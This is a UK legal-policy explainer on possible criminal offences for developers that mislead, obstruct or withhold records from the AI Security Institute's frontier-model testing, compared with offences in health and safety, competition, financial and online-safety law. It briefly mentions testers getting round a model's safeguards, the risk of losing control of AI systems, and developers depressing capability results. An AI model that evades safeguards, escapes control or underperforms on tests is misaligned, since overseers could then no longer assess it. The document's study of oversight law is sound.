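# Criminal offences for obstructing or misleading a UK frontier AI testing body

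## What is the UK's AI testing body, and is it already a crime to mislead it?

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is the part of the UK government that tests frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. It looks for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems, and for weaknesses in the safeguards meant to contain them. The government set it up in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in 2025. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind voluntarily let it examine their models, often before release. No Act of Parliament requires them to, and none deals specifically with developers that mislead AISI.

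Unlike AISI, most established UK regulators have powers backed by criminal offences. Managers who lie in answer to a health and safety inspector's formal demand commit a crime, and so do bankers who shred papers they know a financial investigator will want. If Parliament gave AISI or a new regulator a statutory power to test frontier models, it would have to decide whether to back that power with offences like these, fines alone, or a mixture. That decision depends partly on how much the ordinary criminal law already covers. At present it covers rather little, mainly because AISI has no legal authority to demand answers.

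### What a developer hands over for a test

AISI has more than 100 technical specialists, according to *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), a written statement to the Commons by the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. In a June 2026 Lords exchange, reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, a minister confirmed that AISI had tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and a peer noted that it had found ways around Fable 5's safeguards.

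A test starts with a checkpoint, a version of a model saved at one point in its training. A developer may hold many checkpoints of different strength. The developer usually keeps the file on its own computers and gives the testers remote access so they can send the model questions and tasks. For some tests they need the version that the public will use, which has been trained to refuse dangerous requests and has filters around it. They also need a version without those safeguards for other tests, because safeguards sometimes fail and a model's refusal to plan a cyberattack gives little evidence of whether it could plan one.

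The developer also supplies documents describing the model's training, its safeguards and the results of the developer's own tests. These results are valuable because the developer has had the model for longer and knows how to get the most out of it. Getting the most out of a model is called elicitation. It may involve careful prompting, extra software tools or further training, and it can change a result a great deal. A model that fails a hacking task in a plain chat window may pass it when it can run code and retry.

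The testers cannot check much of this themselves, because the connection shows them only the model's answers. If a developer says that the checkpoint they are testing is the one it will release in three weeks, they cannot tell directly whether a stronger checkpoint exists, whether an undisclosed filter is blocking some of their requests, or whether the company has left its worst internal result out of the file. If the model does badly, they have to judge whether it lacks the ability or whether they failed to elicit it, and the developer's notes on what worked in-house are often the best evidence.

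AISI could detect some deceptions once a model is on sale, by giving the public version the same tasks and comparing the scores. A gap would be suspicious but could have an innocent explanation, since developers keep training and adjusting models up to release. The comparison also comes too late to inform the decision about release, and it can't be made for a model that a company keeps for its own use. These limits matter more than they used to. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI warned that risks are now emerging earlier, during development, which is the stage outsiders see least of.

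Technical methods may eventually reduce AISI's need to trust developers. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) describes an emerging field of AI verification, which helps to check whether companies' claims about how they developed and tested a system are true. Narayan promised in the statement to explore what British hardware expertise could add. Until such methods are in routine use, AISI relies on what developers choose to disclose for much of what it knows about their models.

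### Some legal terms

A crime normally has two parts: conduct, such as making a false statement, and a mental element, the state of mind that the prosecution must prove. Knowledge is harder to prove than recklessness, which roughly means being aware of a risk and unreasonably taking it. In England and Wales, magistrates try less serious offences, called summary offences. The Crown Court tries indictable offences, which carry heavier sentences, and many offences can go to either court. For all of them, the prosecution must make the court sure of guilt. A civil penalty is a fine that a regulator imposes without a criminal conviction, usually on the lower standard that the breach is more likely than not. It can be very large, but it does not lead to prison or a criminal record.

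### Access is voluntary in December 2026

The AI Security Institute describes itself on its website as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, although the minister who now speaks for it is in the Cabinet Office. In either department, a directorate is a team of civil servants with no legal powers beyond those Parliament gives to ministers. Parliament has given ministers no power to demand a frontier model for testing.

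The institute's access to models has depended on developers' voluntary agreement from the start. At the AI Safety Summit in November 2023, leading developers agreed to testing before release. According to Computer Weekly, a previous Commons committee became concerned fairly soon afterwards by accounts that the institute was not getting the models it expected. The committee asked the government which models the institute had tested, which it had failed to obtain, and whether any developer had refused to make changes the institute requested.

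The weakness became public again in September 2026. Kelly (2026) relayed reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that AISI would not get to test the two companies' new models, and noted that Anthropic had now twice declined to submit a model within a month. The White House had asked the companies to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews, and access resumed after 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. On 12 October Narayan told the Commons that, after work with the companies and the US government, AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

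Nobody appears to have deceived AISI in this episode. The companies withheld their models openly and broke no British law, so an offence of lying to testers would have made no difference. A statutory power to demand the models would have made a difference, but the companies would then have faced a British legal duty that conflicted with a request from their own government.

Five weeks later, a cross-party committee of MPs treated the absence of such a power as a defect in the law. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November as HC 689, lists ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety. The second is the lack of statutory powers for model access, and the third is the lack of independent verification of safety claims. The committee praises AISI's work but points out that AISI is not a regulator. In the committee's view, voluntary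 cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

The committee was right to list access and verification as separate problems. A power to demand a checkpoint would get the testers a model, but it would not assure them that it was the right one or that the documents sent with it were complete. Criminal offences mainly address verification, because they make it riskier to give a false answer that the testers cannot detect themselves.

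The committee's summary does not go that far. It recommends "criminalising misuse of models for harm", which covers what people do with a model, not what its developer tells the government. It also acknowledges that most leading developers are headquartered in the United States and China, outside the UK's jurisdiction. Governments usually take about two months to answer a select committee, so a formal reply is not due before January 2027.

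Ministers' statements so far leave the matter open. In *Artificial Intelligence*, an April 2026 written answer to a question about compulsory safety assessments, Narayan (2026) said that the UK believed in regulating the vast majority of AI systems at the point of use, and described AISI's job as building the evidence for government decisions. The tone had changed by 23 September, when Narayan (2026) wrote to the committee's chair that he was keeping the full range of possible interventions under consideration. In the Cabinet Office's press release of 12 October, he promised to legislate "wherever necessary". He told the Commons the same day that the government could not rely solely on developers to assess the risks of their own products.

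But he announced no power for AISI to demand access to a model or answers to its questions. On the same day, AISI said it was not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers and wanted to help industry work out good practice that might later become formal standards. Ministers probably wanted to keep the threat of legislation while protecting a cooperative relationship that had nearly failed a fortnight earlier.

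### The AI agent clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The closest thing to a statutory testing power now before Parliament is in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which originally had a different purpose. The government introduced it in the Commons on 12 November 2025 (*Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Explanatory Notes*, 2025). The Bill builds on the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018, which require operators of essential services such as energy, water and health to protect their computer systems and report serious incidents. As introduced, it extended those rules to data centres, companies that manage other organisations' IT, and certain critical suppliers. That version had no clause on AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision.

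The Bill reached the Lords on 17 June 2026, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* page. On 12 October Narayan said that the government was considering how to strengthen the Bill against the risk of losing control of AI systems, and mentioned the reporting of near misses. On 26 October the Lords added the AI agent clause at report stage, when the whole House votes on detailed amendments.

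The clause works through regulations, which could include powers of inspection and testing. The Bill most naturally applies to organisations that run essential services and the firms that supply them, so an inspector with powers over a hospital trust could examine an AI agent the trust has installed. For an inspector to examine an unreleased checkpoint on a developer's own servers, the regulations would have to cover the company that trained the model, whether or not it supplies an essential service. Otherwise, a developer could stay outside the regime for as long as it kept a model to itself, and AISI knows least about such models.

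The 2018 Regulations forbid a regulated body from intentionally obstructing an inspector, but they enforce this with notices and civil penalties and create no offence. The Bill as introduced kept this approach and raised the maximum penalty for more serious breaches to £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Ministers cannot make conduct criminal by regulation unless the parent Act allows it. If the power behind the AI agent clause covers only financial penalties, a developer that lied to an inspector could face a heavy fine, but its staff could not be convicted of breaking the regulations.

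The clause the Lords added to the Bill can become law only if the Commons accepts it, and even after Royal Assent it would place no duty on developers until ministers had made the regulations. Parliament has also had bolder proposals before it, including the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill and a Lords proposal on executives' liability, but neither has changed AISI's position. Developers can still choose whether to answer its requests.

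### A lie to AISI under the general criminal law

In the case described earlier, a developer's employee tells AISI that the checkpoint it is testing is the one the company will release. The employee knows that the company will release a stronger one instead, and wants to avoid a damaging report. The law described below is that of England and Wales; Scotland has its own.

The employee's conduct fits most of the definition of fraud. Under section 2 of the Fraud Act 2006, a person commits fraud by dishonestly making a false representation, knowing that it is or might be untrue or misleading, and intending by it to make a gain or cause a loss. The maximum sentence is ten years. The employee's statement is false, and the employee knows it. A court would probably find it dishonest by the standards of ordinary decent people, applied to what the employee actually knew. The Act also covers misleading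 and implied statements, so a carefully worded half-truth could count too.

The difficulty is proving an intended gain. Section 5 of the Act limits gain and loss to money or other property, so a better reputation or less trouble does not count. A prosecutor would argue that a company avoids bad reports in order to sell its product, and that sales bring in money. But the defendant must intend to gain *by* making the representation. In *R v Gilbert* (2012) the Court of Appeal quashed a fraud conviction over false statements used to open a bank account, because the trial judge had not made the jury consider that link properly. The link is weak while testing is voluntary, because AISI cannot block a release and the developer could have refused the test and sold the same model on the same day.

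A charge based on loss is also difficult, because the employee does not set out to waste the public money AISI spends testing the wrong checkpoint. The prosecution would have to argue that the employee saw the waste as virtually certain, from which a jury may infer intention. That seems a strained basis for a serious charge. Fraud fits much better where the lie is tied to a payment, such as when a developer deceives AISI to secure a government contract that depends on the test.

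Section 3 of the Act applies to a person who dishonestly fails to disclose information they have a legal duty to disclose, again with intent to gain or to cause loss. A developer that never mentions the stronger checkpoint would be an example, if it had a duty to mention it. Such a duty can come from a statute, a contract or a relationship of trust, such as that between a trustee and a beneficiary. No statute imposes one here. A binding contract with AISI could, but AISI has used a memorandum of understanding for its research partnership with Google DeepMind, and such documents normally record intentions and disclaim legal force.

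A statutory duty to answer AISI's questions would therefore supply the duty missing from a section 3 case, but not the gain or loss that both sections require. To strengthen that part of the case, Parliament would also have to make permission to release a model depend on the test. A developer that gave a false answer to get its model to market would then be gaining money from that answer fairly directly.

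Perverting the course of justice is a more serious charge but less likely to apply. Judges rather than Parliament developed the offence, and its maximum sentence is life imprisonment. The prosecution must prove an act that tends to pervert the course of public justice, and an intention to pervert it. In *R v Vreones* (1891), one of the leading cases, the court upheld the conviction of a man who had tampered with samples of wheat from a ship's cargo so that they would mislead arbitrators if a dispute arose about the wheat's quality.

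A model test differs from the wheat case because no tribunal is in prospect. The Court of Appeal held in *R v Selvage* (1982) that the offence needs legal proceedings that are under way or imminent, or an investigation that might lead to them. AISI settles no disputes and investigates no crimes, and a duty to answer would not turn a routine test into a course of justice. That would change if Parliament also made it an offence to mislead the testers, and officials began to investigate a suspected breach. Someone who then deleted the relevant messages might well face this charge, as well as any under the new Act.

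Using a forged document to mislead AISI could already involve a crime. Under the Forgery and Counterfeiting Act 1981, it is an offence to make a false document, including a computer record, so that someone will accept it as genuine and act on it to their own or another's prejudice. Under the Act, prejudice includes a person accepting the document as genuine while performing a duty, which plausibly covers a civil servant at AISI. A developer that invented a report from an outside laboratory could therefore be committing an offence. But the document has to be false about its own origin, such as who made it or when, so a company's own report containing invented scores is not a forgery.

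The closest fit is section 5 of the Perjury Act 1911, which covers false statements made outside court. It applies to a person who knowingly and wilfully makes a statement that is false in a material particular, meaning one that matters. The prosecution need not prove gain, loss or pending proceedings, and the maximum sentence is two years. The employee's statement about the checkpoint has all the required elements except one. The section covers only documents that an Act of Parliament authorises or requires a person to make, and spoken answers that an Act requires a person to give. No Act authorises or requires anyone to tell AISI anything.

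Whether a lie is a crime depends heavily on the occasion. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) lists a hearing on 13 October 2026 at which representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gave evidence to MPs, followed by AISI's director, Henry de Zoete. A select committee may put its witnesses on oath, though it seldom does, and a deliberate lie on oath is perjury. Telling the same lie to AISI's testers in a meeting would ordinarily not be an offence.

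A statutory duty to answer would close this gap almost by itself, since section 5 applies to any public general Act in force. The duty would need careful drafting, because the section covers spoken answers required "by, under, or in pursuance of" an Act, but only those documents that a person is authorised or required to make "by" one. A defendant could argue that the section doesn't cover a written return required only by regulations, such as those envisaged in the AI agent clause. Parliament could prevent that argument by putting the duty in the Act itself.

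AISI also has an option that needs no legislation. Section 5 covers false statements in a statutory declaration, which is a formal written statement that a person signs before a solicitor or another authorised official. People may make one voluntarily, so AISI could ask a developer to have a responsible employee declare which checkpoint the developer had supplied and that the internal results were complete. Knowingly lying in that declaration would already be a crime. The developer could refuse, and AISI would then have to decide whether to test the model anyway, but AISI would learn something from the refusal.

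Even if developers had a full duty to answer, the 1911 Act would leave much misconduct uncovered. It requires a knowing and wilful falsehood, so an executive who signed off a report without caring whether it was true could avoid conviction. It also bars conviction solely on one witness's evidence that the statement was false, which could prevent a conviction where the only proof comes from one former employee. And it punishes only false statements, so a developer that ignored the question, wiped the logs or cut the testers' connection halfway through a test would commit no offence under it.

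## What do the health and safety, competition and financial services Acts punish?

Companies that ignore an established regulator's questions, destroy their records or turn its inspectors away usually break a law written for that regulator. Three such laws, the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, the Competition Act 1998 and the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, contain most of the options for drafting similar protection for a testing body. Here, "testing body" means AISI or any new regulator with a statutory power to test frontier models.

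All three Acts have a false-information offence, for giving a regulator information that is false or misleading in a way that matters. They also have an obstruction offence, for intentionally hindering an inspector or investigator who is using legal powers. The competition and financial services Acts add a suppression offence, for destroying, hiding or falsifying documents that the regulator needs. The Acts differ on when these offences begin to apply and on the maximum prison sentences, and some of the differences are hard to justify.

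### Health and safety at work

Inspectors from the Health and Safety Executive and local councils enforce the 1974 Act. Section 20 allows them to enter a workplace, question anyone who may know something relevant, demand documents, and have an article tested if it looks dangerous. They do not need to suspect an offence first, so in that respect the Act is a closer model for routine testing than the Competition Act, whose main powers depend on a suspected breach.

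Section 33(1) of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 lists the offences. Paragraph (e) makes it an offence to contravene a requirement imposed by an inspector. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Explanatory Notes* (2008) to a later amending Act give as examples a requirement to provide information relevant to an investigation and a requirement to leave premises undisturbed after an incident. Paragraph (e) contains no mental element and no defence of reasonable excuse, so on its wording a manager who forgets to send a required maintenance log commits the same offence as one who refuses. Paragraph (f) makes it an offence to prevent, or try to prevent, another person from appearing before an inspector or answering a question. This might cover a director who sends an engineer abroad on the day of an inspector's visit to stop the engineer being questioned.

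Obstruction under paragraph (h) must be intentional, and only magistrates can try it. Schedule 3A sets the maximum prison sentence at 51 weeks in England and Wales, but courts must read that as six months until ministers bring a provision of the Criminal Justice Act 2003 into force. In Scotland the maximum is 12 months.

The next offences concern deception. Under paragraph (k) it is an offence to knowingly or recklessly make a false statement when purporting to comply with a legal requirement to give information, or when trying to obtain a licence or other document under health and safety law. A similar offence for applications would be useful if Parliament ever made the release of a frontier model depend on a certificate, because it would cover a false statement in the application even if no official had asked a question.

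Paragraph (l) covers anyone who intentionally makes a false entry in a register, notice or other document that the law requires someone to keep, serve or give. It also covers anyone who knowingly uses such an entry with intent to deceive. Forgery law does not cover a company's own test report with invented scores, but those scores would be false entries under paragraph (l) if the law required the company to keep or submit the report.

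Paragraph (m) covers a person who, with intent to deceive, uses a document issued or required under health and safety law, or makes or possesses a convincing imitation of one. The document used can be genuine. An employer plausibly commits this offence by showing an inspector a valid certificate for one crane as if it covered another. A developer could similarly present a genuine report on one checkpoint as if it covered a different one.

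The Health and Safety (Offences) Act 2008 increased the penalties for these offences, following proposals that stemmed from a 1999 government review. Until January 2009, the maximum penalty for lying to an inspector was a fine, and only magistrates could try someone who defied an inspector's demand for information or stopped a witness from answering. The maximum for the deception offences, and for paragraphs (e) and (f), is now two years in prison. The Department for Work and Pensions said the aim was to deter people tempted to break the law.

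The Executive can also formally demand documents, data or answers through an information notice under section 27. The 2008 Act left a fine as the only penalty for ignoring this notice, even though ignoring the same question from an inspector can lead to prison.

Section 33 also has no suppression offence. If a company shreds records after an inspector has demanded them, a prosecutor can charge it with breaching the inspector's requirement. If the company shreds them a week before the demand, the prosecutor would have to argue that it had obstructed an inspector who had not yet arrived, or find a regulation that required the company to keep them.

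### Competition

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) investigates cartels and abuses of market power under the Competition Act 1998. It can send an information notice under section 26, question individuals under section 26A, and enter business premises under section 27. With a warrant, it can also search business premises under section 28 and homes under section 28A. *Administrative Penalties* (2024), the CMA's policy on fines for non-compliance, warns that failing to comply can delay an investigation and, in the most extreme circumstances, lead the CMA to a different decision. A testing body that received the wrong checkpoint would run the same risk of a delay or a different decision.

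Failing to comply with the CMA's demands was a crime, punishable by a fine under section 42 of the Competition Act 1998, until the Enterprise and Regulatory Reform Act 2013 replaced the offence with a civil penalty from 1 April 2014. Under section 40A of the 1998 Act, as it stood in April 2024, the CMA could impose a penalty on a person who had failed to comply "without reasonable excuse". The old offence carried no prison sentence, so the reform mainly changed who decided the case and how much the authority had to prove.

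Parliament extended the use of civil penalties in the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. Since 1 January 2025 a new section, 40ZE, has allowed the CMA to penalise people who obstruct its officers, destroy documents it has demanded or give it false information, again unless they have a reasonable excuse. A business can be penalised up to 1% of its turnover, plus up to 5% of its daily turnover for each day it still fails to comply with a requirement. For a company with an annual turnover of £10 billion, the limits would be £100 million and roughly £1.4 million a day. For anyone who is not a business, such as an employee, they are £30,000 and £15,000 a day. The daily penalties start only after the CMA has served a provisional penalty notice, so they would put little pressure on a developer that planned to release its model the following week.

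The more serious misconduct is also still criminal. Intentional obstruction is the only offence left in section 42. It carries a fine if the officer enters without a warrant, and up to two years in prison if the officer has one.

Section 43 makes it an offence to intentionally or recklessly destroy, dispose of, falsify or hide a document after the CMA has required its production. It is also an offence to cause or permit any of these acts, though the section specifies no mental element for causing or permitting them.

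Section 44 makes it an offence to give the CMA information that is false or misleading in a material particular, either knowing that it is or being reckless about whether it is. The offence covers information connected with any of the CMA's functions under this part of the Act. It also covers information passed through someone else, if the person supplying it knows that it will be used to inform the CMA.

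That last rule is useful for large companies, where the person who writes to the regulator often doesn't know the facts. If an engineer gives the legal team a false benchmark score, knowing that the lawyers will put it in an answer to the regulator, the engineer commits an offence under a rule like section 44. The lawyers commit no offence, because they believe the score is true. The other two Acts have no equivalent provision, so a prosecutor would have to rely on general principles about crimes committed through an innocent agent.

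The CMA has to choose between the civil and criminal routes. Once it has proceeded against a person under section 40ZE, the same act is no longer an offence by that person under sections 42 to 44. A prosecution prevents a civil penalty only if the person is found guilty. On the wording, the CMA could still impose a penalty after an acquittal, but it could not start with a penalty and prosecute later if worse evidence came to light. A new Act that copied this arrangement would put the testing body under some pressure to decide early how serious a case was.

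### Financial services

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority supervise banks and other financial firms. Their main powers to demand information and appoint investigators are in Part XI of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000. Most of the offences that protect those powers are in section 177.

Simply ignoring a demand under Part XI is not an offence, but the person who made the demand can certify the failure to the High Court, or to the Court of Session in Scotland. If the court finds there was no reasonable excuse, it can deal with the defaulter as if they were in contempt of court, which carries a maximum of two years in prison. If the defaulter is a company, the court can deal with its directors and officers in the same way.

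In *The Financial Conduct Authority v Neville Registrars Ltd*, Mr Justice Morgan (2019) considered who can certify to the court that a demand for information has not been met. FCA investigators had demanded information in April 2018 from Neville, which was not itself under investigation, and replaced that demand with a new one in October. In March 2019 the FCA certified to the court that Neville had not complied. The two sides then settled everything except costs of £1,840. Neville argued that it should not pay, because the certificate had to come from the individual investigator who made the demand. Morgan decided that the FCA could certify non-compliance with a demand that an investigator had made on its behalf. He had little case law to guide him, having found only one earlier application under the section, from 2003.

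A testing body that relied on outside contractors would face the same question unless its Act stated who could sign. Delay would be a bigger problem. More than ten months passed between the first demand to Neville and the certificate. The FCA could presumably have moved faster in an urgent case, but even a quick High Court application might take longer than a developer's final weeks of testing.

Section 177(3) contains the suppression offence. A person commits it if they know or suspect that an investigation is under way or likely, and they falsify, hide, destroy or dispose of a document that they know or suspect would be relevant, or cause or permit someone else to do so. They have a defence if they show that they did not intend to conceal the facts in the document from the investigator.

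Section 177(4) makes it an offence to provide information that is false or misleading in a material particular while purporting to comply with a Part XI requirement, if the person knows that it is false or misleading or is reckless as to whether it is. This offence and suppression each carry up to two years in prison, while intentionally obstructing a search under a warrant carries up to three months. Section 177 contains no separate offence of obstructing an investigator who has no warrant.

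Section 398 of the Act makes it an offence to knowingly or recklessly mislead either regulator while purporting to comply with a requirement under the Act or certain other financial legislation. It applies only where no other provision of the Act creates an offence of giving false information, and the maximum sentence is a fine.

### The offences compared

The table covers the offences described above and the two related non-criminal sanctions. Wherever a court can impose prison, it can impose a fine instead or as well.

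| Provision | Conduct | Mental element | Defence in the text | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health and safety, s.33(1)(e) | Contravening an inspector's requirement | None stated | None | 2 years |
| Health and safety, s.33(1)(f) | Preventing another person from appearing before an inspector or answering, or trying to | None stated | None | 2 years |
| Health and safety, s.33(1)(h) | Obstructing an inspector | Intention | None | 6 months (12 in Scotland) |
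| Health and safety, s.33(1)(i) | Contravening a section 27 notice | None stated | None | Fine |
| Health and safety, s.33(1)(k) | Making a false statement in purported compliance with a requirement, or to obtain a document | Knowledge or recklessness | None | 2 years |
| Health and safety, s.33(1)(l) | Making a false entry in a required document, or using one | Intention; for use, knowledge and intent to deceive | None | 2 years |
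| Health and safety, s.33(1)(m) | Using an official or required document, or making or having an imitation | Intent to deceive | None | 2 years |
| Competition, s.40ZE (civil) | Non-compliance, obstruction, suppression or false information | None stated | Reasonable excuse | For a business, 1% of turnover; for continuing non-compliance, also 5% of daily turnover |
| Competition, s.42(5) | Obstructing an officer who enters without a warrant | Intention | CMA has already taken the civil route | Fine |
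| Competition, s.42(7) | Obstructing an officer who has a warrant | Intention | As above | 2 years |
| Competition, s.43 | Destroying, falsifying or hiding a document after a demand for it, or causing or permitting this | Intention or recklessness; none stated for causing or permitting | As above | 2 years |
| Competition, s.44(1) | Giving the CMA false or misleading information | Knowledge or recklessness | As above | 2 years |
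| Competition, s.44(2) | Giving such information to another person | As for s.44(1), plus knowledge that it will be used to inform the CMA | As above | 2 years |
| Financial services, s.177(1)–(2) (contempt) | Failing to comply with a Part XI requirement | None stated | Reasonable excuse | 2 years |
| Financial services, s.177(3) | Destroying, falsifying or hiding a relevant document, or causing or permitting this | Knowledge or suspicion of an investigation and of the document's relevance | No intention to conceal the facts | 2 years |
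| Financial services, s.177(4) | Giving false or misleading information in purported compliance with a Part XI requirement | Knowledge or recklessness | None | 2 years |
| Financial services, s.177(6) | Obstructing a search under a warrant | Intention | None | 3 months |
| Financial services, s.398 | Misleading a regulator in purported compliance with other requirements | Knowledge or recklessness | None | Fine |

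### Whether the regulator has to ask first

A company can mislead a regulator before it receives any formal demand, for example in an introductory call or a reply to a friendly email. Much of AISI's contact with developers is presumably this informal. Section 44 of the Competition Act would cover such a statement to the CMA if it was connected with one of the relevant functions. The health and safety and financial services offences would usually not cover it, because the speaker would not be purporting to comply with a legal requirement.

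Parliament could therefore make it a crime to lie to AISI without giving AISI any power to compel answers. It could make the testing of frontier models a statutory function and attach an offence like section 44 to it. Developers could still decline to take part, but those that took part would have to be truthful. The drafting could be very short. Section 399 of the financial services Act uses one sentence to apply section 44 to the CMA's functions under that Act. Conversations with testers would probably become less candid, because company lawyers would begin to vet what engineers now say freely.

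The competition offence covering documents is narrower than the financial services one. Section 43 applies only after the CMA has demanded the document, so a firm that hears a raid is coming and deletes its messages the night before does not commit that offence. Since January 2025, section 25B has forbidden this kind of destruction in wording close to section 177(3) of the financial services Act, but the penalty is civil, whereas section 177(3) makes the same conduct a crime.

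Neither provision would fit a model test without changes, because both depend on an actual or likely investigation. In the financial services Act, "investigation" appears to mean the work of an appointed investigator, which would exclude routine supervision. A planned test before a model's release looks more like supervision. A new suppression offence would therefore need to cover tests as well as investigations. Otherwise, a developer could delete an unfavourable internal result the week before a test and argue that no investigation was under way or likely.

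### Half-truths and silence

The main false-information offences in the competition and financial services Acts cover information that is "false or misleading in a material particular". The health and safety offence uses only the word "false". But a court may treat a half-truth as false, which narrows the difference. In *R v Kylsant* (1931), the chairman of a shipping company had issued a prospectus listing the dividends the company had paid over many years. The figures were correct, but they hid that the company had been making trading losses and paying dividends out of money from earlier years. The Court of Criminal Appeal upheld his conviction for publishing a statement he knew to be false in a material particular.

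On that reasoning, a developer that sent a testing body five internal results and left out the worst could be giving false information if the five appeared to be the complete set. A new Act should still include the word "misleading", so that the prosecution would not have to argue that the omission made the information false. It should probably include "material" too, because the health and safety offence has no such limit and, as worded, covers trivial falsehoods.

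The wording of the testing body's notices could matter as much as the statute. If the body asks a developer to "describe" its internal evaluations, the developer can claim that it gave a fair summary. But an answer that leaves out an evaluation is plainly false if the body asked for every internal evaluation of a named checkpoint's hacking ability, with the highest score in each.

Complete silence is harder to treat as a false-information offence, because a person who does not reply has provided no information. Ignoring a health and safety inspector's requirement is itself a crime, while ignoring the CMA leads to a civil penalty and ignoring an FCA investigator can lead to contempt proceedings.

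Silence might also count as obstruction. In *Rice v Connolly* (1966) the High Court held that a man who refused to give police officers his full name and address had not wilfully obstructed them, because he had no legal duty to answer. A developer with a statutory duty to answer could not use that defence. But the case concerned the police, and a court might be reluctant to treat a refusal as obstruction where Parliament had provided a separate sanction for non-compliance.

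None of these offences requires a person to volunteer information that nobody has asked for. If Parliament wanted to punish that kind of silence, it could draw on section 89 of the Financial Services Act 2012, which makes it an offence to dishonestly conceal material facts in order to influence investors. A version for AI testing would need a clear list of what developers had to disclose, such as the existence of a stronger checkpoint, so that staff would know which facts it was an offence to conceal.

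### Recklessness and honest mistakes

The main false-information offences in all three Acts cover recklessness, so an executive who recklessly signs a false answer can be guilty under any of them. This is a clear advantage over the Perjury Act. In a large company, it may be much easier to prove that a manager ignored warnings about a figure than that the manager knew the true one.

The suppression offences differ more. Suppose a company's chat system deletes messages after 30 days, and the company leaves the deletion running after a regulator becomes interested. Under section 43 of the Competition Act, a manager who had received a demand for the messages and realised that they might disappear could be guilty through recklessness, or simply for permitting the deletion. Under section 177(3) of the financial services Act, no demand is necessary, but the manager could escape conviction by showing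 that they did not intend to conceal anything from the investigator, and having forgotten about the deletion might be enough to show this.

Test logs are bulky, and a developer may have good reasons to delete them on a schedule. A new offence that applied as soon as a test was likely, with no defence for innocent deletion, could criminalise much routine deletion. The financial services version avoids this but lets some careless people escape conviction. A testing body could reduce the problem by sending the developer a notice, well before each test, listing the logs it had to keep. Staff who then let those logs be deleted would find it harder to claim that they had forgotten.

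A company that gives false information by honest mistake can face a civil penalty rather than prosecution. Under section 40ZE the CMA does not have to prove knowledge or recklessness, so the company needs a reasonable excuse to avoid a penalty. It might have one if it checked the figure properly and a software fault caused the error. Health and safety law is harsher on failures to comply, since breaching an inspector's requirement can be a crime without proof of fault.

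### Which offences carry prison

The maximum sentence for lying to these regulators or suppressing documents is usually two years. Similar offences can carry longer sentences. Under the Criminal Justice Act 1987, a person who destroys documents relevant to a Serious Fraud Office investigation can receive seven years. But that office investigates serious crime, whereas a testing body would mostly deal with companies that nobody suspected of anything, so two years seems the closer precedent.

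The main exception is section 398, under which the maximum penalty is a fine. A bank employee who knowingly gives a false answer to an FCA demand under Part XI risks prison, but the same falsehood in a routine return that the FCA's rules require under another part of the Act falls under section 398, even if the harm is identical. A testing body would probably receive much of its information in routine returns, such as regular reports on models in training, so a drafter who copied the financial services Act closely could leave many serious lies punishable only by a fine.

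Sentences for obstruction follow no obvious principle. Obstructing a search under a warrant carries up to two years in prison in a competition case but up to three months in a financial services case, although Parliament passed the two Acts only two years apart. Without a warrant, obstructing a health and safety inspector carries up to six months, and obstructing a CMA officer carries only a fine. A drafter can learn little from these penalties about how to punish someone who cuts off a test halfway through. Breaching an inspector's requirement may be a better comparison. That offence carries up to two years, and the prosecution need not prove an intention to obstruct.

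Refusing to cooperate is also treated very differently. Under the Competition Act, a company that refuses risks a civil penalty, while an employee who lies risks prison. A well-advised employee will therefore refuse to answer rather than lie. That would often be better for a testing body, because it can see and publicise a refusal but may never discover a lie. The civil penalty would still have to be large enough that a developer could not treat it as the price of avoiding the test.

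## How have newer laws adapted these offences to technology companies?

Three newer laws apply similar offences to companies whose products are software and whose records are mostly data. The Data Protection Act 2018 governs the use of personal information. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, Ofcom, the communications regulator, polices how social media and search companies deal with illegal and harmful material. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 amended the Competition Act and gave the CMA separate powers over very large digital firms that it designates. The CMA designated Google's search business in October 2025, so at least one frontier developer already has to answer demands under these powers about part of its work.

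Lying to a regulator and destroying evidence are crimes under all three laws, much as they are under the older ones. The newer laws differ more in what the regulator can demand, how large a fine can be, and whether a particular manager is accountable for the company's response.

### Tests and demonstrations

Under section 100 of the Online Safety Act, in force since January 2024, Ofcom can send a company an information notice requiring it to generate information that does not yet exist. If Ofcom gives at least seven days' warning, it can also use the notice to require the company to let an Ofcom official watch remotely while a system runs or the company performs a test. Ofcom could, for instance, tell a video platform to set up accounts for imaginary 13-year-olds and show Ofcom what the algorithm recommends to them.

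Schedule 12 allows inspectors visiting UK premises to demand a test during the visit, again with seven days' notice. An audit can also include a test, with 28 days' notice. The CMA has a similar power over designated firms under section 69 of the 2024 Act, and can also make a firm change its usual conduct, for example by showing some users a different ranking of results. Health and safety inspectors could already have a dangerous article tested, but the newer powers let regulators make the company run the test itself.

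A power to test models would need a similar provision, so that refusing to run a test would breach the notice, just as refusing to hand over a document would. But Ofcom's remote power only lets it view what the company's test produces, whereas AISI's testers send a model their own tasks and adapt them to its answers. If they could only watch, the developer would control how the model's capabilities were elicited, and it may well prefer a low score. A new Act would have to let the testing body use the model directly and specify the checkpoint, the tools and the safeguards to be switched off.

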